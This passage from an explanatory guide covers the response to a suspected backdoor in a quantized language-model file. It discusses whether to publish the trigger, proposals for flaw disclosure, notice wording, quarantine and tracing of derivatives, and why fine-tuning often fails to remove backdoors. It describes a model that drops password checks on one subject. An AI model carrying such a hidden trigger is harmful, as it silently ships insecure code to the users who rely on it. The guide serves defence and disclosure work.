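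Publishing the trigger would let anyone use it against the copies still running, but withholding it would prevent the owners of derived models from testing whether they inherited the backdoor. A reasonable compromise is to publish the hashes, the harmful behaviour and the remedy straight away, and to give the trigger privately to the hub, the hosts and known publishers of derivatives. A CVE record has to distinguish the vulnerability from similar ones and cite a public source, but it doesn't have to include a working attack.

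Keeping the trigger secret only delays attackers, because once the file's hash is public, they can find the file and run a trigger search on it. If the trigger is an everyday phrase that users may type by accident, the case for publishing it immediately is stronger, because users can then avoid it.

### Proposals for disclosing flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process for AI, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The intent is what the publisher says the model should do, with measurable targets where possible. The scope lists the model's limits and the known problems that the publisher won't fix soon. A flaw therefore doesn't have to be a security problem, and the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model but not in another.

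The process has four main steps:

1. The reporter submits prompts and outputs, and argues that they contradict the model card.
2. The publisher checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour falls within the scope. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
3. If the publisher rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the reporter isn't allowed to see.
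4. If the report succeeds, an automated system keeps the examples and periodically tests later versions for the same flaw.

This would suit the payment-service case in some ways. The company wouldn't have to prove that anyone planted the behaviour, and it could use the stored prompts to check whether a replacement file had the same problem. The independent panel would matter most if the publisher were the suspect.

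The definition depends heavily on the model card, however, so it covers few violations when the publisher promises very little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that cards lack a common standard, and describe the one for Mistral's base model as too sparse for their process. They would partly solve this by adding any sufficiently common use to the scope, even if the publisher hadn't planned for it. A converter's card may say only that the file is a 4-bit copy of another model. The panel could treat that as a promise that the copy behaves roughly like the original, but it would have to decide how much loss of quality is acceptable.

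The process also takes a lot of work. The DEF CON event was its first large trial, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The organizers had written a model card with unachievable claims to give participants plenty to attack, and they had a team in the room to explain what a good report needed. A volunteer who converts models in the evenings could not offer similar support. Cattell and colleagues expect reporters and publishers to settle most cases without the panel, but the trial suggests that even the first review can overwhelm a small publisher.

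*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and other researchers, focuses on outsiders who test general-purpose AI systems. It recommends standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone a flaw might affect. Legal protection would help someone whose contract with a host forbids probing the model, but a company's promise not to take action doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. Sending reports widely is also riskier for a backdoor than for most flaws, because every additional recipient could leak the trigger.

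FLARE-AI lets a reporter fill in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in all, and send it to selected developers, hubs, databases and coordinators. The tool doesn't store the report on a central server, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of reports about unfixed flaws. The recipients can then fix the problem or coordinate a response, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains.

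Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, and the payment-service case could be one of these. The tool suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. If the engineer enters only the original model's name, the report could go to a developer who had nothing to do with the fault and not reach the converter.

### Wording an unconfirmed finding

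A public notice should separate what the company observed from what it suspects. For the payment-service case, it might read:

> The file with the SHA-256 hash below omitted a password check in 46 of 50 answers to prompts on one subject. The developer's full-precision model did so in 3 of 50. We don't know the cause. We have informed the hub, the converter and the developer, and recommend using another copy until they have investigated.

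The notice should link to the hash, settings and test results, with the trigger removed if necessary. This gives users enough information to act. While the cause is unknown, the notice should not use the words "malicious" or "backdoor", or call the converter an attacker. The company should say whether anyone outside it has repeated the test, and add a date so readers can tell whether the notice is current.

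The report to a coordinator should also mention whether the finding is already public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this is critical for setting priorities, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about it.

### Withdrawing the file and tracing its copies

During an investigation, the hub can quarantine the file by blocking new downloads but keeping the file and its history. Deleting the repository instead may destroy the evidence and let someone else register its name. If the hub leaves the page up with a warning, users who come back to check on a model they already have will also see the warning.

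If the file is signed, the right response depends on whether the signing key was stolen. If it was, the publisher should revoke the key and re-sign its good models with a new one. If the key is safe but the publisher signed a bad model, publishing the file's hash for users to block is better than revoking the key, which would also cast doubt on all the publisher's other models. Sigstore's public log can't erase an old signature, so a verification tool may keep accepting the bad file unless it also checks a list of blocked hashes.

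Investigators then have to find the derivatives. They can start with models that name the file as their base, but most models on Hugging Face don't name one. Searching for the file's hash will find exact re-uploads, and hosts can run this search on their own servers. Lineage tests on the weights can find undeclared fine-tunes. Investigators need to test each derivative separately with the trigger. If a CVE record lists untested derivatives as "unknown", the CNA should resolve that status within a reasonable time, though it can remain "unknown" if nobody investigates (5.1.6).

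The company also has to deal with the code the model has already written, because deleting the model won't restore missing password checks. The saved logs show which programs need review.

### Replacing the model or retraining it

For a user, replacing a bad conversion is usually better than repairing it, because the developer's weights are available and converting them again takes far less work than proving that a repair worked. Retraining becomes necessary when no clean copy exists, for example because the developer's own training data was poisoned. The developer can then go back to a version saved before the poisoned data entered training, if it has one.

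Fine-tuning on clean data sounds like an easy repair, but it often leaves the backdoor in place. Wei, Liu and Zha, in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, studied why in image classifiers. They fine-tuned backdoored models on clean images, then examined models along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones and beyond:

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*_old + *t*(*θ*_new − *θ*_old)

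The model at *t* = 0 is the backdoored one, the model at *t* = 1 is the fine-tuned one, and the model at *t* = 2 has weights that have moved twice as far in the same direction. For three of the four attacks, the backdoor stayed about as strong from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1. The researchers had used all the clean images available to them, so a lack of data wasn't the reason. Because clean images never contain the trigger, nothing in the training penalizes the model for responding to it.

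At values between 1 and 2, the attacks succeeded much less often, while performance on clean images hardly changed. Wei and colleagues therefore designed a repair that moves the weights as far as possible from their starting point while keeping the error on clean data below a set limit. It changes only one or a few layers, to avoid overfitting a small dataset. It also limits the overall size of those weights, because scaling them up would increase the distance without changing the model's decisions. They report that the repair matched and often outperformed eight other defences against seven types of attack.

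These results come from image classifiers, so a repair for a language model needs separate evidence. Li and colleagues studied adapters that become harmful after quantization. They had good results from retraining on correctly labelled examples, but they knew which task to protect. After any repair, the developer should test the model with the original trigger, paraphrases of it and partial versions of it. If nobody has found the trigger, a drop in suspicious behaviour on ordinary prompts is poor evidence that the backdoor is gone.

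### If the publisher disputes the finding

If the converter denies altering anything, their best defence is to publish every input to the conversion and let an independent party rebuild the file. An exact match would rule out tampering during quantization and leave only the inputs to investigate, but a mismatch alone wouldn't prove tampering.

The converter can also challenge the test. The engineer may have used the wrong chat template, counted harmless answers as failures or selected the worst prompts. At DEF CON, spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. This is another reason for the company to give the converter its full log, including the answers that showed nothing wrong.

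If a CVE record exists, anyone can dispute the finding, the decision to assign an identifier or the wording (4.6.1). The CNA should try to settle the matter directly before a formal dispute begins. Members of the CVE Program must show a record's "disputed" tag and the explanation for it wherever they display the record (4.5.3.11). If the CNA concludes that there was no vulnerability, it can reject the record and must explain why. The CVE rules do not place these obligations on other websites that copied the original warning, and the hub decides for itself whether to restore the file. The converter should therefore ask the company to correct its notice and send the correction to everyone who received the first report.
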